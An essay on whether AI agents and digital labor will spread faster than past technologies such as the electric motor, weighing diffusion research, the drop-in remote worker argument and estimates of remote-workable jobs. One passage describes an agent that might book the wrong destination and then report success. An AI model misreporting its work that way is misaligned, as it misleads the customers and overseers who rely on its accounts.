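# Why software agents and digital labor might spread faster than physical technologies

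## How technologies spread and where the delays come from

Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through an economy, tends to be slow. Electric motors took about forty years to displace steam and water power in American factories, and computers took decades to change office work. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its use becoming widespread.

AI agents have reopened the question of whether that lag has to be long. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Digital labor is work done by such agents that a firm would otherwise pay a person to do at a computer. Some writers expect digital labor to spread much faster than electricity or the personal computer did, because firms already own the machines needed to use it and could assign it work much as they would a new remote employee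 (the "drop-in remote worker"). Others reply that lack of access to the machines was only one of several causes of delay. Judging between these views requires some idea of what the causes were and how much each one mattered.

### Chatbots and agents

Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on text. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network receives each word as a list of numbers, and during training it has to supply the missing last word of each passage. In practice, the unit is the token, which is a short word or part of one. Providers charge by the number of tokens in a model's input and output. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference.

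An agent works toward a goal by choosing a step, carrying it out with a tool, reading the result and choosing again, until it reaches the goal or gives up. A chatbot only replies to a message and waits for the next one. If two invoices disagree, a chatbot can list the likely reasons, but an agent with access to the accounts can open both files, find the discrepancy and draft the correction. Some of an agent's tools are APIs, interfaces through which one program calls another without a screen.

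Ordinary software around a model turns it into an agent. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call this software a scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools that give a model memory and let it act on its surroundings. Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do because every step is another round of inference. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system using 2.6 billion tokens, for $916.92, or about 35 cents per million tokens. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the single prompt behind the project ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor a definition of human intervention. The project is therefore better evidence of the price of tokens than of what agents can do alone.

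### From invention to widespread use

Hall's survey of economic and sociological research, *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004), separates invention (a new idea), commercialization (putting the idea into practice) and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) adapts this kind of scheme to AI. It defines invention as the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation as the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion comes last and, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, includes the changes to processes, organizational structures, laws and norms that support adoption.

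Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay, pairs methods with benchmarks, products with studies of whether they improve people's work, early adoption with surveys, and later adaptation with economic indicators. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about a method, but it doesn't show whether anyone has built a useful product or whether firms that buy the product will change how they work.

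Deployment means making a capability available to users in a product. Diffusion, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Surveys that count users can also overstate diffusion. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use covered only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Use has grown since then. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite a tracker in which the share of employed adults using generative AI for their job rose from 33 percent in mid-2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. However, someone who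 asks one question a week counts as much towards that share as someone who hands over half their job.

When plotted against time, the number of people using a technology usually follows a stretched S. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off as the technology runs out of new users. Hall describes two mechanisms that produce this pattern.

One reason technologies spread gradually is that firms expect different benefits from them. A firm adopts when its expected benefit exceeds the cost. If c(t) is the cost at time t, and F(c) is the share of firms whose expected benefit is at most c, then the share that has adopted is 1 − F(c(t)). Many firms expect a moderate benefit, and few expect a very large one or almost none. As the cost falls steadily, a few firms therefore adopt first, then many, then the last few.

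The other mechanism is that people learn of a technology from its users, much as they catch an infection. If A is the share of the population that has adopted and k is the rate at which word spreads, A grows at a rate of k × A × (1 − A). Growth is about 25 times as fast when half the population has adopted as when 1 percent has. Both mechanisms produce the same curve, so its shape alone is not enough to determine why diffusion is slow in a given case. The pace also varies by technology. Clothes washers took more than 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while video recorders took less than ten.

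Hall also points out that the choice is really between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits of a technology arrive over years, but much of the cost, especially of learning to use it, comes at the start and cannot be recovered. A firm that is unsure of the benefit therefore gains something by waiting. Software that a firm can rent by the month is cheap to try but also cheap to abandon.

### Six causes of delay

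The research on past technologies gives many reasons for the lag, and they fall reasonably well under six headings.

| Cause of delay | What has to happen before use spreads | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing equipment | Firms buy new machines and retire those they have | Physical |
| Infrastructure | Someone builds the networks on which the machines depend | Physical |
| Falling prices | The new way of working becomes cheaper than the old one | Partly physical |
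| Learning | Users find out how to work with the technology, and suppliers how to improve it | Not physical |
| Reorganizing work | Firms change layouts, tasks and procedures, and governments change rules | Mostly not physical |
| Trust | Adopters see enough evidence to stake money or customers on it | Not physical |

The electric motor is the standard example. In 1898 motors supplied about 4 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing, by Hall's figures, and their share levelled off near 90 percent around 1940. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the electrified share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

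Factory owners already had working plants suited to steam or water power, and scrapping them to install electric motors did not pay. Many owners instead left their factories largely unchanged and added motors in an arrangement known as group drive, in which each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines.

Power supply was the other physical obstacle. Cheap electricity required large central stations and long transmission lines, which required investors and regional utilities that could escape regulation by individual towns. The rates customers paid did not fall substantially in real terms until after 1914–1917. Labor, the alternative, also became more expensive. Hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before, after war and then legislation had closed off mass immigration from Europe.

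The large gains came when manufacturers built new plants, where each machine could have its own motor (unit drive). Without heavy shafts overhead, the building could be lighter and have a single story, and managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant. Manufacturing output relative to labor and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute this faster growth to the new factories together with the changes in the labor market.

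The delay caused by learning is harder to isolate, but comparing countries helps. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after the United States had its regional networks, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this quick catch-up to Britain's position as a follower, which let it adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Some of the American delay was evidently time spent working out how to use the technology.

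David and Wright say less about trust, although they count the risks facing adopters among the features of American electrification. Hall's survey has better evidence that risk matters, reporting that American plants were more likely to adopt three advanced manufacturing technologies in industries where demand and technology were more predictable and where used machinery sold for more. A buyer who can recover some of the money by reselling the machinery needs less confidence to begin. With AI, the doubt is often about how well it performs in the field. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

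Reorganizing a factory around the electric motor was partly a physical job, because a new layout often needed a new building. A firm that hands its invoices to an agent can keep its building as it is, but the record of computers gives reason to doubt that reorganization will be quick. Hall cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that put the full cost of adopting networked personal computers at about ten times the cost of the hardware, and explains that such systems also require training, related equipment and a different organization. An IMF article (2025) describes a similar burden for each major technology. Steam required moving workers into factories, electricity required new production lines, and information technology required reshaping firms' administration. The physical share of the work arguably shrank from steam to information technology, but firms still had to reorganize.

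David and Wright warn that the electric motor's adoption curve cannot predict how computers will spread, because the pace depends on future private decisions and public policies. The same caution applies to software agents. The motor's history can suggest which causes of delay to look for, but not how many years adoption will take.

### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their essay that AI's transformative economic and social effects will take decades. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to matter a great deal. But a better model has no economic effect until somebody builds a product on it, people learn to use the product, and organizations and laws adjust. They think each of these steps has a speed limit, and that more capable models would not remove those limits, because many of them lie outside the technology. In the guide they write that effects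 will be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change a reader's mind about the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor's core claim is hard to dispute. They themselves call it very weak, almost a tautology for anyone who shares their picture of how technology affects society. Their claim that the spread of AI will take decades is much stronger, because it requires the stages to be slow for AI in particular. Households in the 1990s waited years for computers and internet connections to become affordable, while a new AI capability reaches its users at once. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that removing this bottleneck "probably made diffusion slightly faster," but writers who expect digital labor to spread quickly think it matters far more.

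### Why the speed matters

The same technology can affect workers very differently depending on how fast it arrives. Esposito and Zhang built a model of an economy to measure the difference. In the model, firms give a task to AI when the computing power and the human time spent on review and correction cost less than having a person do it. Entrepreneurs also use AI to develop new products, some of which eventually need employees. Esposito and Zhang then raised the efficiency of AI computing by 50 percent and cut the effort of starting a new project by 25 percent.

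When the whole efficiency gain arrives at once, paid hours immediately fall 4.58 percent below their level in an economy without the gain, then recover after about three years. When the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent, reaching their low point near year 3.8 and recovering around year 6.8. In a country with 100 million full-time workers, the largest drop in hours equals about 4.6 million jobs in the sudden case and about 230,000 in the gradual one. Real wages initially fall by 9.23 percent in the sudden case and dip by 0.10 percent in the gradual one.

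The difference arises because an established firm can save labor on its existing output at once but needs time to find customers and build capacity for additional output, so hours fall before expansion restores them. If existing products could scale up instantly, even the sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that scaling up takes time, which Esposito and Zhang relate to David's earlier work on electrification and computing. Speed matters whenever products scale up at the benchmark pace or more slowly, and a gain that spreads over two years then lowers hours by 1.1 to 1.9 percent at the worst point.

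American payroll data through the first quarter of 2026 show no drop as large as a sudden gain would cause. The data are consistent with the gradual case, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that they are equally consistent with AI having had no effect on payrolls. The model also assumes that firms have what they need to deploy AI in their existing work, and its seven-year pace is based on the spread of generative AI so far, which people have mostly used as an aid. Agents that take over whole jobs could spread at a different speed.

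## The drop-in remote worker argument and its critics

The best-known argument that agents could spread much faster than earlier technologies comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Its first part, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, mainly forecasts how capable models will be by 2027. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could fully do the job of someone like an AI researcher.) Aschenbrenner makes his five-step argument about diffusion in only a few paragraphs, where he describes the drop-in remote worker.

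1. The models of 2024 already had enough raw ability for a decent part of many people's jobs. Fixable limitations kept them from using it.
2. Three ingredients were missing: the background knowledge that an employee picks up through onboarding, the capacity to work on one problem for weeks and not just minutes, and the ability to use a computer as a person does.
3. Developers will probably supply all three by about 2027. The result will be an agent that joins a firm, reads its documents, messages colleagues, uses the firm's software and completes large projects alone.
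4. Weaker models need laborious integration, because firms have to change workflows and build infrastructure around them. A full substitute for a remote employee needs very little, because the firm has already organized its work so that remote employees can do it.
5. Integrating the weaker models will plausibly take longer than removing their limitations.

If all five steps hold, firms will still be struggling to use the weaker models when the full substitute arrives, and the economic value of AI could jump. Aschenbrenner calls this a "sonic boom."

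The evidence for step 1 is that the same base model can do much better with later improvements. Aschenbrenner reports that when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested agents built on GPT-4, they scored 5 percent with the base model alone, 20 percent with the extra training GPT-4 had at release, and nearly 40 percent with better training, tools and scaffolding. However, an agent that fails most of the test tasks is still far from doing a whole job.

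Work on long problems has advanced the most of the three ingredients. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of thought and several million equal months. Models in 2024 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the Google team of agents that built an operating system used 2.6 billion tokens. That would be about 200 years of full-time human work by Aschenbrenner's conversion, which suggests that the conversion is no longer useful. Agents reread a lot of text, so the number of tokens they can process is no longer a good measure of the work they can finish.

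Agents can also use a computer, operating ordinary software through the screen, but how dependably they do this is an open question. Onboarding is the least complete of the three ingredients. An agent can read a firm's documents and old messages before it starts, but a new employee also spends the first month making mistakes and having colleagues correct them.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which makes it hard to test early. Aschenbrenner expects weaker models to spread slowly, so slow adoption of current agents is not evidence against the argument. The step also assumes that the full substitute arrives all at once. An agent might well replace a bookkeeper years before it can replace a lawyer, and the boom would then be many smaller ones spread over a long period. Aschenbrenner acknowledges some of this, noting that regulation or social choices could slow the rollout in medicine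 and law and that progress might stall at "expert chatbots."

### Hiring instead of investing

The argument differs from the history of the electric motor mainly in how the technology enters the firm. A factory owner had to invest in motors, and often in a new building, while the old plant still worked. Firms would bring in a drop-in remote worker through hiring, which they do all the time. They already have a wage budget, managers who assign work, a way to issue accounts and passwords, and a trial period for new staff. A firm that didn't like the agent could stop paying for it. Hall's observation that adopters wait because they cannot recover their initial costs would therefore apply less strongly, though a manager who spends weeks instructing an agent cannot recover that time.

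Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of a firm's remaining human staff leave each month and the firm gives every vacated post to an agent. After n months, people hold 0.98ⁿ of the original posts. That share falls to one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 months, without the firm dismissing anyone. If a factory replaces 5 percent of its remaining old machines each year, half of them are gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. On these assumptions, posts turn over nearly five times as fast as machines.

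The 2 percent rate is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. At 1 percent a month the halfway point comes after 69 months, and at 3 percent it comes after 23. A single rate also leaves out differences among staff. If long-serving employees leave less often than recent recruits, the jobs that depend most on experience will be among the last to become vacant.

Turnover determines how often a firm has an opening, but not whether an agent can fill it or whether the people in neighboring jobs can work with one. Firms willing to dismiss staff could adopt agents faster than turnover implies, while firms that trust agents with only some jobs would adopt them more slowly. Hiring agents avoids most of the delay of replacing equipment, but it doesn't reduce the delay caused by lack of trust.

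### Do the boldest users set the pace?

Scott Alexander, a writer and physician, replied to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply, objects to the cases from which Narayanan and Kapoor had inferred that AI spreads slowly. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute relied on about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these still run on decades-old statistical methods.

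Alexander points out that a hospital buying such a tool has to hold meetings, pay the vendor, hire specialists to connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors. Chatbots spread among doctors without any of this. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. Many people use chatbots against company policy. On this view, the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and cautious institutions matter less. Chatbots are "near-trivial to integrate" because they are general and resemble people in some ways, so a lawyer can consult one much like a paralegal.

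The results of such surveys depend heavily on what counts as use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors also used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Both surveys could be accurate, since "clinical decisions" may cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. But the American Medical Association's figures show little sign of rapid change in the more serious uses.

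Alexander's evidence is also hard to apply to digital labor because a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without permission, while an agent that does a job needs accounts, access to records and authority to send messages or spend money, which usually only the institution can grant. Some employees will lend an agent their own accounts, but an agent can hardly fill a vacant post without the firm's knowledge.

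Alexander is also less concerned with the average firm than Narayanan and Kapoor are. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories face little regulation, know the technology well and could use it to speed up their own research. Alexander concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms would have to build robots and refit factories. A few early adopters could therefore change a great deal while most firms still had few agents. In that case, Alexander could be right about AI's importance and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about its diffusion.

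Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer is that "deployment is not diffusion." Their most striking evidence is that under 1 percent of ChatGPT users turned to thinking models on a given day. But they report in their guide that use rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 introduced a switch that chose automatically when to use a thinking model. Access alone had not produced widespread use, but the remaining obstacle was having to choose the model from a menu, and one product update removed most of it. Delays caused by how a product works can evidently be short, but this is less obviously true of delays caused by how a firm works.

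The guide also criticizes a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. Social networks such as Facebook, Instagram and Twitter usually grow slowly at first because they are useful only once other people have joined. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix started with a limited catalog and a subscription fee. Threads, a social network that drew on Instagram's existing users, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then proved somewhat disappointing. The guide adds that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users. People can try a service out of curiosity within two months, but they need longer to change how they work.

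Esposito and Zhang make a better comparison by counting years from each technology's first usable product. Generative AI took seven years from the release of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to reach its present 45 percent of employed American adults. The internet took about as long to reach that level, and the personal computer took sixteen years. If the count starts instead from the products that became the mass standard, the personal computer took about twelve years from the IBM PC in 1981, and generative AI took about three and a half from ChatGPT in 2022.

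Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that instant deployment made diffusion only slightly faster therefore seems about right when AI is compared with the internet, but it seems to understate the difference when AI is compared with the computer, at least when counting users rather than hours of use. Adoption is lower among firms. The US Census Bureau found that 24 percent of businesses with employees used AI in October 2026, up from 17 percent in November 2025, when it first asked the question in this form. Because a firm would have to decide to use a drop-in worker, the adoption rate among firms is more relevant than the rate among individuals.

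### Learning on the job

Aschenbrenner remarks that a smart new hire is not very useful five minutes after arriving but quite useful a month later. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, doubts that agents improve on the job in this way. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he gives the example of rewriting automatically generated transcripts. Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's leading models, could technically do this, but it could not improve over time or learn his preferences, so he still hired a person. He estimates that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear.

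Aschenbrenner suggested that a model could be onboarded by giving it a great deal of text at once. That text would include only what the firm has written down. An editor who has had a year of corrections also knows things that the firm never wrote down. A model that starts each assignment from the same state would need those things as instructions, which somebody would first have to write. Patel thinks models lack the ability to retain what they learn on the job, called continual learning, which is central to the hiring analogy.

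In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also notes that the laboratories were training specific skills into models in advance, such as making a consultant's slides. He infers that the laboratories expect models to remain poor at learning on the job, because a model that could pick up such skills at work would not need the preparation. The inference isn't conclusive, since people also arrive at work with years of schooling, and a company may train a common skill in advance just because thousands of customers want it on the first day.

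One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay replied that something other than learning on the job limits most useful tasks. The commenter thought simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired work) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's own podcasting tasks. An agent could run the training itself, but nobody had yet turned this into an easy feature. If that is right, part of the obstacle is a missing product of the same kind as GPT-5's switch.

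Patel expected the laboratories to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and expected it to be real but partial progress. He thought learning at a human level might take another five to ten years, arriving between about 2030 and 2035. Late 2026 is too early to judge that forecast. For now, the objection applies least to jobs with written procedures and quick feedback, and most to jobs in which an employee's value builds up over years with the same clients or colleagues.

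### New firms and slow incumbents

If established firms are slow to reorganize, new firms might set the pace. A new firm has no old procedures to change and no staff to persuade, so it could organize its work around agents from the start. The history of the electric motor offers some support for this, since the large gains came from new plants and not from motors added to old ones. Despite the doubts about learning, Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that people overlook the collective advantages AI workers would have.

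Esposito and Zhang provide evidence from the computing era. American firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998. Their employment grew by 43 million over those twenty years, while employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million. Each year's new firms kept about 80 percent of their initial payroll after five years.

These numbers show that new firms can come to employ a large part of the workforce, but computers may have had little to do with it. New firms appear in every period, and later entrants gained ground across most industries, including those that did not make technology. If computers were the reason, older firms should have lost more ground, and newer ones gained more, in industries more exposed to automation. By 1982, incumbents in industries with exposure one standard deviation higher had indeed lost employment equal to about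 5 percent of the industry's 1978 total, relative to other industries. The corresponding gain among newer firms was about 6 percent by 1998, but its margin of error was larger than the estimate. These changes also took place over twenty years, so if agents spread through new firms at the same speed, entry would do little to support the prediction of rapid diffusion.

New firms might form faster this time. Esposito and Zhang cite one study in which firm formation rose by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with the tasks of starting a business. Another study they cite found about 20 percent more startups in more exposed industries. Through the first quarter of 2026, however, newly opened establishments in more exposed industries did not add more jobs than those in comparable industries, and existing establishments in exposed industries were not shrinking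 detectably faster.

Payroll is a poor measure for this question, because a firm that relied on agents would have few employees to count. Its sales would be better evidence. A new firm also has to find customers, obtain approvals and prove that its product is reliable, and Esposito and Zhang note that AI may make a prototype cheap without turning it into a business. New firms can therefore avoid the burden of reorganizing more easily than the need to earn trust.

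### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined three *AI 2027* authors in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build the interfaces and workflows it needs. They also agree that if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

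This is close to step 4 of Aschenbrenner's argument, in which integration is slow before a threshold and quite different after it. The disagreement is over when and how the threshold comes. The median forecasts of the three *AI 2027* authors for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will build it in a laboratory alone, because it will require feedback from real-world use, which limits how fast it can be developed. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

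All of them thought in 2025 that the world of early 2029 would probably look basically the same as it did in 2025. None would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. According to the statement, a human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure but won't accidentally send the customer to London and then report success. Anyone deciding whether to let an AI agent fill a vacant job unsupervised may care more about rare, absurd failures like this than about the agent's average score.

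The drop-in remote worker fits awkwardly into this agreement. An agent could do many ordinary office jobs without matching top humans at everything, so it could arrive before strong AGI. The joint statement assumes that in this earlier period AI will mostly be a tool that cannot work alone for long. That description already fits poorly with agents that can finish a day's programming. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team allows that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI if the last stretch of progress toward it is slow.

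According to a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise the assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The normal-technology thesis depends on the cost of integration, and an assistant that needed no set-up would be evidence about that cost as well as about capability. Revising the assessment would therefore be consistent with the advice that a breakthrough should not change anyone's mind about the thesis.

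Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made the most recent statement from this side in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organization called STABL on November 10. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still see human and organizational change as the main limit on the pace of AI's effects. They criticize both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat them as permanent. If clinical trials hold back new drugs, for example, they would next ask how to make trials faster. On this view, the diffusion lag is partly a choice, and institutions could shorten it by reforming themselves.

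Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This finding matters most for Alexander's scenario, which depends on AI automating AI research. It is weaker evidence about the drop-in remote worker because most office jobs don't require publishable research, though many involve long assignments without easily checked answers.

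## How much work can be done entirely through a computer

An agent without a robot body can take over only the work that a person could do through a computer, so the importance of the drop-in remote worker argument depends on how much of the economy that work makes up. The best-known estimate, 37 percent of American jobs, comes from research on the COVID-19 lockdowns. It is a sensible estimate of how many people could have kept working from home, but far fewer jobs seem to consist entirely of computer work.

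### Counting jobs and counting tasks

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that 37 percent of US jobs can be done from home. Because these jobs pay more than average, they account for 46 percent of wages. The estimate uses O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that includes surveys about what each occupation involves. Dingel and Neiman picked 15 survey answers that would each rule out working from home, then counted the jobs in the remaining occupations. For example, they excluded an occupation if most respondents worked outdoors every day, if the average respondent used email less than once a month, or if moving objects was very important to the job.

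Dingel and Neiman call this an upper bound because the tests exclude jobs with features that clearly prevent working from home but miss many features that only make it difficult. The tests classified nearly all of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, which seemed reasonable while schools were teaching remotely. Leaving teachers out would lower the estimate by about six percentage points. When the two economists instead rated every occupation by their own judgment, they estimated that 32 percent of jobs, accounting for 42 percent of wages, could be done from home. The two methods give different results for some occupations that matter for AI. The survey tests exclude travel agents and telephone operators, whose work a software agent could plausibly do, but include childcare workers and mail clerks.

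Holgersen, Jia and Svenkerud (2021) reached a similar total with another method. In *Who and how many can work from home?*, they asked people on an online job platform to judge written descriptions of each occupation's tasks, and estimated that about 38 percent of Norwegian jobs could be done from home.

In 2025, Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, examined which work AI agents might soon automate. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify every task description in O*NET by whether a person could do the task from home with a computer and an internet connection, and he checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labeled 34 percent of tasks remote. But only 18 percent of occupations had their three most important tasks all labeled remote, and only 13 percent had their top five all labeled remote.

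The 34 percent and the 37 percent are close mostly by coincidence. A college professor can prepare lectures and grade papers remotely, but also teaches in a classroom. The whole job counts toward Dingel and Neiman's 37 percent, because a professor can teach by video if necessary. In Barnett's data, the job would add a few tasks to the 34 percent, and it would not count toward the 13 percent if the model classified classroom teaching as in-person work. Barnett gives a similar explanation for the gap, which is that people lowered their standards for adequate remote service during the pandemic.

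The strict test is also hard to pass, since one in-person task is enough to fail it. If remote tasks were scattered at random, only 0.34⁵ of occupations, or about 0.5 percent, would have five out of five. The actual figure of 13 percent means that remote tasks cluster heavily in certain occupations. Even so, most of them lie elsewhere. If occupations have similar numbers of tasks, the fully remote 13 percent can hold at most 13 of the 34 percentage points, which leaves about three fifths of remote tasks in jobs that also have important in-person duties. (Barnett's percentages count occupations and not workers, so a rare occupation weighs as much as a common one.)

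An agent can fill a vacant post, as a new hire would, only if the whole job can be done remotely. To give agents the remote tasks in mixed jobs, a firm has to split up those jobs and find people to do the rest, which is the kind of reorganization the drop-in worker was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much work people do from home now

Aschenbrenner's argument relies on firms having already arranged their work so that remote employees can do it, but relatively few jobs are fully remote in practice. *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 percent of full-time American employees worked only from home in the year to August 2026, 26 percent split the week and 62 percent worked entirely on site. About 26 percent of all paid workdays in July 2026 were worked from home, little changed from 28 percent in June 2023. The share was 7 percent in 2019,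 before it jumped in 2020 (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023, *The Evolution of Work from Home*, for the 2019 and 2023 figures).

Fully remote jobs are better suited to software agents than hybrid jobs are. In the 2023 article, Barrero and colleagues describe fully remote jobs as mostly technical support, payroll processing, telephone sales and customer service, and routine administration. These jobs involve little teamwork, and an employer can usually monitor the work or judge the result easily. The same features should make them relatively easy to give to an agent. People who split their week between home and the office tend to save meetings, training and mentoring for their office days, and those tasks would be harder to give to an agent.

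Twelve percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of jobs that agents could do. Many people who commute to an office spend the day at a computer, and colleagues a few desks away already contact them by email. An agent could do such a job even if the employer would never let a person do it from home. The share of jobs that agents could fill without much reorganization is therefore hard to estimate, but it is likely well below 37 percent.

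### Poorer countries

Dingel and Neiman also applied their American classification to 85 other countries. Fewer than 25 percent of jobs in Mexico and Turkey could be done from home, compared with more than 40 percent in Sweden and the United Kingdom. This method assumes that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. Dingel and Neiman also cite a study by the economist Fernando Saltiel, in which surveys of workers in ten developing economies produced shares of only 5 to 23 percent. The share was about 5 percent in Ghana and 9 percent in Laos, compared with 14 and 21 percent under the American classification. *The distributional consequences of social distancing on poverty and labour income inequality*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, reviews other research in which local surveys also gave lower shares.

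Working from home is also a worse stand-in for computer work in these countries. Dingel and Neiman mention research showing that the share of jobs that can be done from home rises substantially in some poor economies if it includes small family farms, which could keep running under a lockdown. Farming involves physical work, such as harvesting, that a software agent can't do.

The newer *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) looks at automation directly and lets the results vary by country. It used a Google model to classify 18,797 tasks in each of 124 country contexts. A task counts as exposed if current technology could take over or reorganize a meaningful part of it with adequate quality and reliability and at a workable cost. The cost condition is an improvement because an agent that is cheap compared with an American salary may be expensive compared with a Ghanaian one.

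### What automating remote work would add to output

If AI could do all remote work, the gain would depend on how well remote work can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When remote labor becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other labor, firms raise their ratio of remote to other labor by about σ percent.

As remote labor becomes more abundant, its share of national income falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Barnett illustrates the first case with agriculture, which mechanization helped shrink to 1 or 2 percent of American output, and the second with British textiles, which grew into a leading industry during the Industrial Revolution as machines made them cheaper.

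To calculate the gain, Barnett uses a standard formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote labor, N is the amount of non-remote labor, and A is the general level of productivity. The weight of remote labor, α, is 0.34, based on the task labels. The formula represents AI as a large increase in R.

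In Barnett's pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1. If A, R and N all start at 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.34/R + 0.66/N). As R grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its original level. More remote labor can't raise output above that level, because there aren't enough people to do the in-person work.

Some people who lose remote jobs to AI would move into non-remote work. Out of every 100 workers, 34 start in remote work and 66 in non-remote work. If half of the 34 switch, the non-remote group grows from 66 to 83, or by a factor of 1.26, and the ceiling rises to 1.26/0.66, about 1.9. Barnett says the economy would double in this case.

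The optimistic case uses σ = 10. The table shows the formula's results for both cases, and for σ = 1 as a comparison, assuming that half of the displaced workers move to in-person work.

| Remote labor multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 100 | 1.9 times | 5.6 times | 31 times |
| 1,000 | 1.9 times | 12 times | about 300 times |

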